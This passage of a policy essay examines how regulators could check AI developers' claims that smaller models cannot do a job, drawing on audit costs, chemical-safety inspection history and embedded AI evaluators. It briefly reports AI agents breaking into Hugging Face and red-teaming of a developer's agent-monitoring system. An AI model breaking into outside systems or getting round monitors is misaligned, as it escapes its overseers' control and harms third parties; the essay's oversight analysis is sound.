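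A similar proposal in Congress, a draft of the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI license private organizations to audit models. Frontier companies would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations. Transformer reports that the bill had little chance of passing in this Congress. The draft would have authorized $100 million for CAISI, while a more modest bill that is moving forward allows $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both, as saying that the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

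A registry makes auditors easier to find but does not train any. It may even hide the shortage, since it could list firms that check hiring software for bias alongside firms that can fine-tune a small model. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with tiered certificates and specialty endorsements, and a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. An endorsement for infeasibility claims should require an auditor to have built a working alternative at least once. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but those aims will often conflict. If an annual deadline arrives before there are enough good auditors, developers will hire whoever is available.

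The laws could still increase the supply of auditors over time. University graduates have little reason to become AI auditors today because the work depends on a few developers' goodwill. An annual legal requirement offers steady employment, and some of the people it attracts could later review infeasibility claims. The shortage would probably be worst in the first few years.

### What the refund test would cost

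The final comparison requires running both systems on 3,000 claims, for a total of 6,000 runs. At $4 per run, which is a generous allowance for a refund, this would cost $24,000.

Harder tasks can be far more expensive. The research organization Epoch AI set a budget of $300 per problem for its FrontierMath Erdős test of difficult mathematics. At $300 each, 6,000 runs would cost $1.8 million.

The reviewer must also tune the alternative before the final test. Suppose this takes ten rounds of 500 trial claims each, or 5,000 more runs. Two engineers work on it for four months, and a statistician spends two months on the design and analysis. Refund specialists, who earn $40 an hour, take ten minutes to judge each of the 3,000 claims, or 500 hours in all.

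For the engineers and the statistician, assume a salary of $195,000, the top of AISI's ordinary range, with overheads adding half as much again. Each month of their time then costs about $24,400. Only the salary comes from a real reviewer, and the rest of the plan is an illustration:

| Item | At $4 a run | At $300 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 runs in the final test | $24,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 5,000 trial runs | $20,000 | $1,500,000 |
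| Two engineers for four months | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| One statistician for two months | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| Specialists for 500 hours | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$308,000** | **$3,564,000** |

At $4 a run, staff account for 86% of the cost. Paying the engineers and the statistician $1 million a year each, with the same proportion of overheads, would raise the total to about $1.3 million. At $300 a run, computing makes up so much of the cost that salaries barely affect the total.

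These totals leave out the developer's own time, legal costs and any appeal, and they cover only one alternative. Each additional alternative, such as the frontier model without internet access, would add at least 3,000 runs, which cost $12,000 at the lower price and $900,000 at the higher one. When runs are expensive, a reviewer with a tight budget would be tempted to skip these alternatives and might miss the one that works.

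If AISI spent its whole annual budget on tests, it could pay for about 290 at the lower price or about 25 at the higher one. CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 32 at the lower price or fewer than three at the higher one.

Testing fewer claims saves money but can leave the result undecided. In the earlier example with a 4-point gap and a 6-point margin, about 1,750 claims would have been just enough. At $300 a run, stopping there would have saved $750,000. The reviewer can't know that number beforehand, but could test the claims in batches and stop once the answer is clear, provided the statistician sets a stricter standard to allow for the repeated checks.

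Staff time limits refund reviews more than computing does. Each review takes ten person-months of engineering and statistics, so a team of ten could complete 12 a year. The AI Office would need a quarter of its safety unit to form such a team. Twelve reviews might be enough if few developers file claims, or if the office checks a random selection and heavy penalties deter the rest. A rule that brought in 200 claims a year, each needing a fresh review within months, would exceed the team's capacity.

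### Whether reviewers can close the gap

Reviewers may always lag behind developers, who can pay several times as much and hire away the people reviewers train. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for "tours of duty", which would bring in good people but also mean replacing them every few years. Chemical inspectorates have also been short of staff, even though their industry changes much more slowly.

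The comparison with developers' total spending is misleading, because a reviewer only has to find out whether a much smaller system can do one job, not build a frontier model. Ten person-months is a small project by a developer's standards, and many competent engineers whom a frontier company would never hire can fine-tune an open model. Reviewers of refund claims could recruit from that larger group. Pessimism about reviewers' resources is better justified for long, open-ended tasks, where both the runs and the engineers are expensive.

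#### Shared tests

Some of the software already exists. AISI publishes its Inspect evaluation tools for anyone to use, and METR has built an open platform, Hawk, on top of them. These save a reviewer from writing the code that runs the systems and records their answers. The reviewer still has to supply the refund claims, the correct decisions and the returns policy. Preparing these took much of the effort in the example.

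Sharing saves more when several developers make the same claim. Suppose reusing the test cases and an earlier small model cuts the engineering from eight person-months to two. Each later review would then take four person-months in total, and a team of ten could complete 30 a year instead of 12. Reviewers would still have to redo some of that work each time because retailers' policies differ.

#### Pooled experts

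Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract work they lack the skills for, or form a consortium. For the refund test, a machine-learning firm could do the engineering while a retail consultancy judged the claims. Either arrangement suits infeasibility reviews because each case requires knowledge of a different task, and no single organization could keep all that expertise on staff.

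Governments can pool their work too. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that AISI and the AI Office share evaluation tools, agree on who tests which system, recognize each other's results and fund training together. AISI has already run joint tests with institutes in the United States, Japan and Singapore. The proposed arrangement would let the AI Office benefit from AISI's non-European engineers without employing them. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep work involving sensitive information separate, though, and a developer's trial records would be sensitive. A test of an open small model on the retailer's data would be much easier to share.

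When organizations share experts, the supply of reviewers can look larger than it is. METR assesses models from the leading developers, works with AISI and assists the AI Office. Adding up the experts available to each body would count METR's staff more than once, even though they can only do one review at a time.

#### Developer fees

Money is the easiest part of the gap to close. In the earlier example, keeping the frontier refund agent was worth $20 million to its developer. A fee of $308,000 would be about 1.5% of that. A fee of $3.6 million would be 18%, which is harder to justify, but a developer with a genuine claim would still gain by filing in either case.

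A flat fee would be unfair to small companies. A developer whose agent earns only $200,000 would have to drop a true claim because the review costs more than that. A levy on all developers in proportion to their revenue would avoid this. But it would make each claim nearly free to file, so the regulator would probably have to combine the levy with a smaller filing fee.

The AI Office can't use fee income to pay salaries above the EU scale, so fees alone do not solve its hiring problem. It could use the money to contract outside teams, as long as the office, rather than the developer, chose them.

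#### AI-assisted auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. In the refund test, AI agents could write training code, search the logs for cheating and compare the developer's list of trials with its computing records. They could also search 40,000 pages of documents for a mention of a successful small model, so a developer would gain less by hiding one there.

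The size of the benefit is uncertain. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondents thought that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. If the reviewer's engineers sped up by the same factor, the eight months of engineering would fall to between four and six, but a team of ten would still complete fewer than 21 first-time reviews a year.

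Much of the remaining work is hard to automate. People must still agree on the task and the margin with the developer, interview its engineers and decide difficult refund claims. An AI system that graded the refund claims could make the same mistakes as the systems under test, so the specialists would have to check a sample of its grades. The reviewer should also avoid using the developer's own model for any of this work, because the company making the infeasibility claim would then be supplying the tool that checks it.

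## How chemical safety regulators fared with too few inspectors

Chemical safety regulators have been short of specialists for decades, and they too have had to judge companies' claims that their plants were safe enough. A fire at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, is one well-documented case.

### The Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012, a steel pipe burst in the refinery's crude unit, where heat separates crude oil into its components. Some of the leaking liquid turned into a vapor cloud that surrounded 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 escaped, but about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment.

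The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is a federal body that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes. Its *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) traces the failure to sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil eat away at steel. It thins a pipe fairly evenly over a wide area, so the pipe tends to burst rather than leak. Sulfidation corrosion occurs at every refinery that processes crude oil, and it attacks ordinary carbon steel much faster than high-chromium steel.

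Chevron's specialists knew all this. They had a large part in writing the industry's guidance on sulfidation, and staff had recommended replacing the entire pipe with more resistant steel. But in 2006, the formal review required before a change to equipment considered replacing only a small section. A 52-inch length of carbon steel stayed in service and later burst. In 2009, the specialists recommended inspecting every component of the most vulnerable pipes, and a company newsletter repeated the advice in 2010. The refinery's managers had not acted on it by the time of the fire.

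The resistant steel was the safer alternative. Chevron never had to explain in writing why that steel would not work, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no documented, thorough analysis of the option, so a regulator would have had no infeasibility claim to check.

Chevron did have to carry out a process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong in a plant and what would prevent it. Its 2009 analysis of the crude unit covered this pipe but did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak. The analysis listed general safeguards, such as suitable metals and effective inspection, with no evidence that they worked. The metallurgists who understood the problem took no part in the analysis.

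### The state's inspectors

Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, had seven inspectors and a manager to oversee process safety at nearly 1,700 facilities, including 14 refineries. Only one of the eight had a technical background, a degree in chemical engineering. They usually looked at a company's hazard analysis only after an accident or a complaint, or during a targeted inspection, and they had no power to accept or reject it.

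Between 2006 and the fire, Cal/OSHA carried out three planned inspections at Richmond, which took 150 hours in total and produced no citations. This is very weak evidence that the refinery was complying with safety rules. At about the same time, federal inspectors in a special refinery program spent roughly 1,000 hours on each inspection and found an average of 11.2 violations. At that rate, 150 hours would have turned up only one or two.

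Cal/OSHA had too few inspectors to match the federal inspections. If each of its seven inspectors worked 1,700 hours a year, the team had 11,900 hours a year in total. Inspecting all 14 refineries at the federal program's depth would have taken 14,000 hours, or about 14 months of the whole team's time, leaving nobody to visit other facilities.

In November 2011, Cal/OSHA investigated a complaint about another plant at the refinery that received material from the crude unit. Employees told the inspectors that they were finding more corrosion and that supervisors ignored them. One said that anyone who raised an issue a couple of times got "labeled a 'pest.'" Cal/OSHA issued no citations. After the fire, significant sulfidation corrosion turned up in that plant too. An AI regulator that relies on whistleblowers could have the same problem, because a tip about a smaller model is useful only if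 someone on staff can follow it up.

### An assurance that nobody checked

The crude unit had already caught fire once, in January 2007, when sulfidation corrosion destroyed a short, removable section of pipe. The fire injured one worker and forced people living nearby to stay indoors. Chevron then wrote to Contra Costa County's hazardous materials program that it had upgraded the unit's piping to a better metal, calling this an inherently safer solution. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later learned that Chevron had replaced only the short section that failed.

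Anyone reading that letter would have thought the hazard was gone from the whole unit. It is unclear whether Chevron meant to mislead the county or somebody just wrote a careless sentence. Either way, an inspector with very little expertise could have checked the letter by asking for a list of the replaced sections and comparing it with a diagram of the unit.

A developer might similarly write that it "tested smaller models and found them inadequate" when one engineer had tried one model for an afternoon. Asking for details of the trials takes a reviewer very little effort, and an evasive answer would be a good reason to investigate further.

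### The county's engineers and safety ordinance

Contra Costa County had far more staff for its workload than the state regulator, Cal/OSHA. The county's five engineers covered about 45 facilities, or nine each, while each Cal/OSHA inspector had more than 240. All five had engineering degrees. Two had worked at refineries, and two others had worked at chemical plants and taken part in refinery audits.

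Inspectors audited each facility about once every three years. They audited Chevron's Richmond facility in February 2011, 18 months before the fire there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the audit did not address sulfidation corrosion or whether Chevron's safeguards worked.

The law the engineers were applying partly explains this. The county's Industrial Safety Ordinance, in force since 1999, goes further than state and federal rules. The City of Richmond adopted an almost identical ordinance in 2001, which the county's engineers enforce. But the Richmond ordinance only required Chevron to "consider" inherently safer systems. Chevron did not have to adopt one or show that its existing safeguards were good enough.

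The safety plan that Chevron filed under the ordinance in February 2013 listed infeasibility as one of the grounds on which Chevron might decline a safety recommendation. The ordinance did not require companies to support such a claim with any analysis.

The engineers could still have suggested improvements to the crude unit's hazard analysis. When they found a violation, they issued an "ensure" item, which the facility had to fix. They could also issue a "consider" item, a suggestion that went beyond the rules. They issued no "consider" items about the hazard analysis, and they told the Board that they did not use them enough. Whether an engineer issued one depended largely on what that engineer knew.

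Pay was also a problem. The refinery staff who dealt with inspectors earned an average of $187,630 in 2012, almost twice as much as the county's engineers. The county had been unable to fill one engineering post for more than three years. Fees from companies covered most of the program's costs, but the engineers' salaries came through the county's general budget, which had been shrinking. Fee income therefore did not let the county offer high enough salaries, and the AI Office has the same problem with its fixed pay scale.

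| Agency | Inspection staff | Facilities covered | Average salary in 2012 | Work at Richmond before the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal/OSHA | Seven inspectors and a manager | Nearly 1,700 | $100,536 | Three planned inspections from 2006, taking 150 hours in all |
| Contra Costa County | Five engineers | About 45 | $96,875 | Audit in February 2011 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, regional office | Four full-time and two part-time inspectors | About 1,100 | $125,000 | Inspection in 2010 |

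### The federal record

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a risk management program for facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from its regional office tried to visit each refinery every three years and spent two or three days on each visit examining a single process. At Richmond in 2010, they concentrated on damage from hot hydrogen, which had caused an accident that killed seven workers at a Washington State refinery that April. This was sensible, but it meant they were looking for a different kind of steel failure.

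OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had even less contact with refineries. In 1992, it said it would enforce its new process safety standard mainly through comprehensive planned inspections. It carried out none at an oil refinery in the ten years before March 2005, when an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180.

OSHA began its special refinery program in 2007. Each inspection took about 40 times as many hours as an ordinary OSHA inspection, and OSHA described the program as the most effective of its kind in the agency's history. In 2010, Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, said the agency lacked the resources to run it permanently. The program ended in 2011, partly because it took so much time. California never adopted it because the state already had a dedicated process safety unit, which had seven inspectors.

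EPA's inspector general found in 2009 that over half of the facilities the agency classed as high-risk had never been inspected or audited, although the program had been running for ten years. EPA itself was responsible for 296 of these uninspected facilities. At 151 of the 296, a worst-case accident could affect at least 100,000 people.

From 2010 to 2012, EPA told its regional offices to inspect 5% of their facilities each year and to reserve a set share of those inspections for high-risk ones. At that pace, inspecting every facility once would take 20 years. Checking AI developers' infeasibility claims at the same rate would do little to deter false ones. With $20 million at stake, as in the earlier example, the penalty would have to reach $380 million even if every check uncovered the truth.

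### Britain's inspectors and the case for matching industry

Britain's Health and Safety Executive spends much more time at each refinery than Cal/OSHA does. It has about ten to inspect, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that a team of specialists, including experts in process safety, mechanical engineering, electrical equipment and human error, devotes 80 to 150 days a year to each one. If these are eight-hour days, each refinery gets 640 to 1,200 hours a year, while Cal/OSHA's planned inspections at Richmond averaged about 23 hours.

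British inspectors also have a stronger legal position. A company that runs a major hazard site has to submit a safety case, a written argument that it has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". It must show that no other practical measure could reasonably reduce the risks further. This is very close to an infeasibility claim, and the company bears the burden of proof. The regulator can reject the safety case and require more safety measures. Assessing a typical new safety case for an offshore installation takes 100 to 300 hours.

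Britain inspected refineries far more thoroughly than California did, but higher pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. Senior British specialists who inspected onshore sites, including refineries, earned about $86,000 to $102,000 in 2011 and 2012, much the same as Cal/OSHA's inspectors. Those who inspected offshore installations earned more, roughly $116,000 to $148,000. British refineries may have paid their own staff less than Chevron did, which would have made it easier for the regulator to compete for workers.

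The Board argues that a regulator's knowledge must "at a minimum match that of industry" to assess a safety case properly. It did not test this claim, and its own account of Richmond supports a weaker conclusion. Chevron had as much expertise in sulfidation as almost anyone, but its managers did not follow the experts' advice. An inspector would have needed only to know that sulfidation affects every crude unit, notice that the hazard analysis left it out, and ask what Chevron's own metallurgists had recommended.

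That still takes some knowledge, and most of Cal/OSHA's inspectors probably did not have it. A reviewer also needs more skill when the company's experts have never studied the safer option, because the company has no internal advice for the reviewer to find. If an AI developer has already run careful trials of smaller models, a reviewer who can read the results critically may be enough. If the developer has run none, the reviewer needs engineers who can build the alternative.

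Regulators can also train inspectors themselves instead of hiring them from industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a training center in Tennessee, with simulators that copy the control rooms of the plants it regulates. Candidates need a recommendation from a qualification board before they can inspect on their own.

It is hard to say how much safer the British approach makes a plant. The Board points to a fall in oil and gas leaks from offshore installations in Britain and Norway. But Britain's offshore inspectors had higher pay and the power to reject a safety case, so the fall does not show which of these helped, or whether refineries would get the same benefit.

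### Scarce staff or weak law

The aftermath of the Richmond fire helps to separate the two causes. Cal/OSHA had every reason to examine the refinery closely, and it issued 25 citations with proposed fines of nearly $1 million. Only one concerned a hazard analysis, and it was about dangers from neighboring units. None concerned Chevron's failure to install the better steel or to show that its safeguards worked, because California's rules did not require either. In two citations, Cal/OSHA accused Chevron of ignoring the industry's guidance on sulfidation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board doubted that these would survive a challenge, because the guidance states what companies "should" do and never uses the mandatory "shall."

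More inspectors before the fire could therefore have asked awkward questions about the pipe, but they could not have ordered Chevron to replace it.

By contrast, inspectors in the federal refinery program, who enforced a standard nearly identical to California's, found about 11 violations per inspection. Many violations had evidently gone unnoticed because nobody had spent enough time looking.

| What went wrong | Whether more or better-trained inspectors would have helped | Whether a stronger legal duty would have helped |
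|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked Chevron's 2007 letter | Yes, with a simple check of records | Somewhat, if it punished misleading assurances |
| The hazard analysis left out corrosion | Partly, since a trained reader might have noticed | Yes, by requiring a review of how equipment can corrode or crack |
| Chevron listed safeguards without showing that they worked | Very little | Yes |
| Chevron narrowed the plan to replace the pipe | Very little, since inspectors could not penalize an inadequate review | Yes |
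| High-risk facilities went years without an inspection | Yes | No, since EPA already had the power to inspect |

If the AI Office doubled its staff, it would be in much the same position as Contra Costa's engineers when reviewing AI systems like the refund agent. It could ask whether the developer had considered a smaller model but could not insist on a good reason for rejecting one. If the EU instead adopted a strict duty without adding staff, developers would write detailed justifications that hardly anyone would read.

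### What California changed

California addressed both problems in its 2013–14 budget, which let the state charge refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 new posts in the process safety unit. If all 15 went to inspectors, the unit would have 22 inspectors. Under the earlier assumption about working hours, they would need a little over a third of their time to inspect all 14 refineries every year as thoroughly as the federal program did. But the state kept its cap on inspectors' salaries, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board expected the unit to still struggle to attract and retain experienced people.

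A safety rule that took effect in October 2017 requires refineries to review how their equipment could corrode or fail, analyze possible safety measures in order of effectiveness, and document whether their safeguards work. Chevron's 2009 analysis included none of this.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had also asked California to have technically competent staff review every refinery's hazard analysis, but the state did not adopt that requirement, according to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Instead, the regulator can request an analysis, and refineries must audit their own compliance every three years. The Board accepted this as an adequate alternative in July 2021. That seems generous, since Cal/OSHA's inspectors could already read hazard analyses before the fire but rarely did, and being able to request them helps only if the regulator has staff with time to read them.

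The public also gets more information than it used to. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018) describes a related state rule under which facilities report safety indicators to state and local agencies each year and the state publishes them.

In both decisions, the Board judged the content of the new rules and gave no figures for accidents, leaks or inspections. Its approval is good evidence that California's rules improved, but it does not show that refineries became safer. The published indicators could eventually help answer that question, but they would need to be compared with data from refineries in other states.

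### The federal duty to analyze safer technology

EPA's 2024 rule went further than California's ordinances by requiring some plants to act on what they found. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal to undo most of that duty, describes its three steps:

1. Refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the program's strictest tier must evaluate safer technologies and alternatives.
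2. Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. These plants are within a mile of another such facility, have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis, or are refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, to make fuel.
3. The same plants must adopt at least one practicable passive measure, such as a containment wall, or other measures that give at least as much protection.

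When a plant's owner finds in its own hazard analysis that an option is impracticable, it is making an infeasibility claim. The most likely outside check would be an EPA inspection. The 2024 rule also requires an independent compliance audit after an accident, so an auditor might see the finding too.

Either check could easily be superficial. In 2014, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that companies sent EPA only a brief summary of their hazard analyses, without the reasoning behind them. An inspector with two or three days at a refinery would have to judge whether the refinery could stop using hydrogen fluoride. Converting or replacing the unit that uses the chemical can cost from $50 million to $900 million, so the company would probably present extensive documentation.

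#### EPA's reasons for rescinding it

The proposal, published in February 2026, would abolish the second and third steps and limit the first to new processes. EPA bases much of its case on cost, estimating that adopting the safer measures would cost $168.7 million a year and the practicability assessments $27 million. Plants that must complete all three steps would spend a total of $208.9 million a year. Accidents at those plants cost an average of about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The duty would therefore have to prevent 75% of that damage to pay for itself, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would.

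This is a serious objection, although the accident costs leave out some kinds of damage, and a ten-year average can miss a rare disaster.

EPA also argues that the existing program works. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before any plant had to comply with the 2024 duty. EPA estimates that 72% of the 662 plants that would have to complete all three steps had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. But a plant can go years without an accident while a pipe thins, as happened at Richmond.

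The 662 plants had accidents with effects beyond the site at about six times the rate of the other facilities in the program. They had 27% of these accidents, a share the agency presents as reassuring, but make up less than 6% of the facilities. Some of the difference arises because having an accident is one of the things that puts a plant in the group.

EPA is also concerned that changing a process can create new hazards, and it considers owners best placed to decide whether a change is worthwhile. It sees little benefit in a practicability assessment that leads to no action. Years of good internal advice at Richmond did not get the pipe replaced, which supports that last point. But the 2024 rule requires action as well as analysis, and EPA would remove both requirements.

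EPA would instead concentrate on plants with poor records and, where necessary, order safer technology through enforcement cases. This would save well-run plants a lot of money. But it depends on inspectors finding the badly run plants, ideally before an accident, and the inspector general's 2009 findings give reason to doubt they would.

Under the 2024 rule, companies must report why they declined certain safety recommendations, such as those on natural hazards or plant siting. EPA expects that removing these reports would save about $130,000 a year nationwide. The case for removing them is hard to understand, since they cost so little and give overworked inspectors something specific to check.

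#### New Jersey's experience

New Jersey already had similar requirements under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. In 2019, EPA found that accident rates in places with such requirements were no lower than the national rate, and it used this to justify repealing an earlier federal version of the requirements. By 2022, EPA had decided that New Jersey's numbers were too small to support any conclusion, since the relevant industries there had between zero and two accidents a year.

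The later view is sounder. More informative measures would be how many plants changed a process because of a review and how often the state rejected a company's reasons for not changing one.

#### Critics and the current position

The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* reports objections from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group. The group notes that companies reported 131 accidental chemical releases to the Chemical Safety Board in 2025, up from 83 in 2021. These numbers do not necessarily contradict EPA's, which stop at 2023 and cover only facilities in its own program, but they make it harder to argue that the problem is going away on its own.

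EPA also wants to bring its rules back into line with OSHA's. Adam Finkel, who used to direct OSHA's work on health standards, told The New Lede that OSHA's requirements are always the weaker ones. The Richmond case supports his claim on safer technology, which OSHA's process safety standard does not require companies to use.

EPA stopped taking comments on the proposal on 10 April 2026. Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) counts the proposal as the fourth major round of changes to the program since a fertilizer explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, in 2013. Democratic administrations have tightened the rules each time, and Republican ones have loosened them.

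The 2024 rule remains the law for now, but plants do not have to analyze safer technology until 10 May 2027, so inspectors have had no chance to show how they would handle a finding of impracticability under the rule. A plant manager who expects the requirement to be dropped before that date has little reason to pay for the analysis.

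## Secondment, embedded evaluators and who pays the auditor

Chevron's metallurgists had known for years that the Richmond pipe was vulnerable, while outside inspectors came every few years and mostly read documents. Moving people between companies and reviewers can narrow that gap in knowledge. A developer can lend staff to a regulator temporarily, which is called secondment. A regulator can post its own staff inside the company. Or a developer can admit an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems.

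Seconded or embedded evaluators are attractive for checking infeasibility claims mainly because they may learn about trials that never reach a report. Suppose an engineer spends four days in March fine-tuning a small model to settle refunds, gets a promising score and then moves to another project. The only records may be a chat thread and a line in the log of computing jobs. A reviewer who arrives in October and asks for "all evaluations" will probably see neither, and the developer's lawyers may not know they exist.

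A regulator's on-site inspector could have heard about the trial in March and ordered the developer to hand over the results. An embedded evaluator could have heard about it too, but would have needed the developer's consent to pursue it. An engineer seconded to the regulator would not have been there, but would have known that abandoned trials leave traces in the computing logs and could have told the regulator what to ask for.

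### Borrowing and hiring from industry

Governments already borrow specialists in other fields. von Knebel describes British schemes that bring finance professionals into government departments, and a Canadian program that aims to place 50 outside leaders in the public service, some of them from technology companies.

This is harder in AI because few companies have the relevant experience. An engineer on loan from the refund agent's developer can't review that developer's claim. One on loan from a rival would see the developer's prompts, costs and plans, and then return to the rival a year later. Borrowed engineers are more useful for work that concerns no particular company, such as drafting a standard request for trial records or teaching permanent staff to fine-tune small models. Von Knebel warns that the regulator may end up more dependent on industry than before if its permanent staff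 learn nothing.

Safety institutes have often hired people from AI companies outright. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined AISI from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. These recruits have no job waiting at their old company, but they may still own shares in it. In the United States, federal officials generally commit a crime if they work without a waiver on a matter that affects their own investments. Britain can delay or restrict a departing official's next job for up to two years. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their former institution can forbid it if it conflicts with the institution's interests. These rules cover public servants, not private evaluators such as METR.

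Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes reviewers lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher enforcers beforehand. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found leniency among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office.

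One possible explanation is that lawyers prove their skill by winning cases in public, whereas hardly anyone notices when a patent examiner lets a weak application through. Reviewing an infeasibility claim is more like examining a patent, because a reviewer who gives up after one half-hearted attempt at a smaller model leaves little evidence of having gone easy on the developer.

### Inspectors who stay on site

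The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. It has long limited each posting to seven years so that inspectors don't grow too close to plant staff.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, even though inspectors were stationed on site. The US Government Accountability Office (2004), in *Nuclear Regulation*, found that these inspectors had known about clogged air monitors and acid deposits on the lid. They did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. This looks more like ignorance than regulatory capture. Similarly, an embedded evaluator who studies rogue agents could hear about a small refund model in a meeting and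 not realize that it undermined an infeasibility claim.

Infobae reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station resident examiners. The record of bank supervision is not very reassuring. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. Beim relied on interviews at a single institution after the crisis, so his report can't show how much of this came from working inside the banks. Evaluators in a voluntary arrangement are also in a weaker position than bank examiners, because a developer can send them away and a bank cannot.

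In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. They knew the aircraft far better than FAA staff did, but they still worked for Boeing. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US House transportation committee investigated. Its report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when a new flight-control system activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

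The Boeing case is the most worrying precedent for infeasibility claims, because the missing information was a test result that people with a duty to the regulator already had. In a 2016 survey cited by the committee, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded reported undue pressure. An AI developer's own oversight team could likewise be a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, even with excellent access to trial records.

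### What AI developers had allowed by December 2026

METR had worked briefly inside AI companies before any of them promised more. In results published in March 2026, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring also lasted three weeks.

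Outside researchers had less time to investigate a more serious incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers initially got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Reading the 40,000 pages of logs in the earlier refund example without AI would have been equally impractical, since three people working eight-hour days for six days would each have to read about 278 pages an hour.

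#### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It says that embedded evaluators will be able to follow the decisions that govern how a company builds and deploys its models. A reviewer who follows those decisions might learn why the developer dropped a smaller model. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share, about $200 million a year, would be more than twice AISI's budget.

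The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's safety evaluations directly, although Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it would presumably like to keep the joint business. Anthropic lists economic independence among its conditions for evaluators, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition.

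CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced the access on 15 October for six METR employees, who get company hardware, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. An engineer might not think of an abandoned refund model as part of that subject, so a law on infeasibility claims should entitle embedded evaluators to ask about any trial of a safer system.

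#### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, but the access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's team can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from the team for reasons that include "technical infeasibility", another claim that outsiders would struggle to check.

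The newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives more of the terms. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

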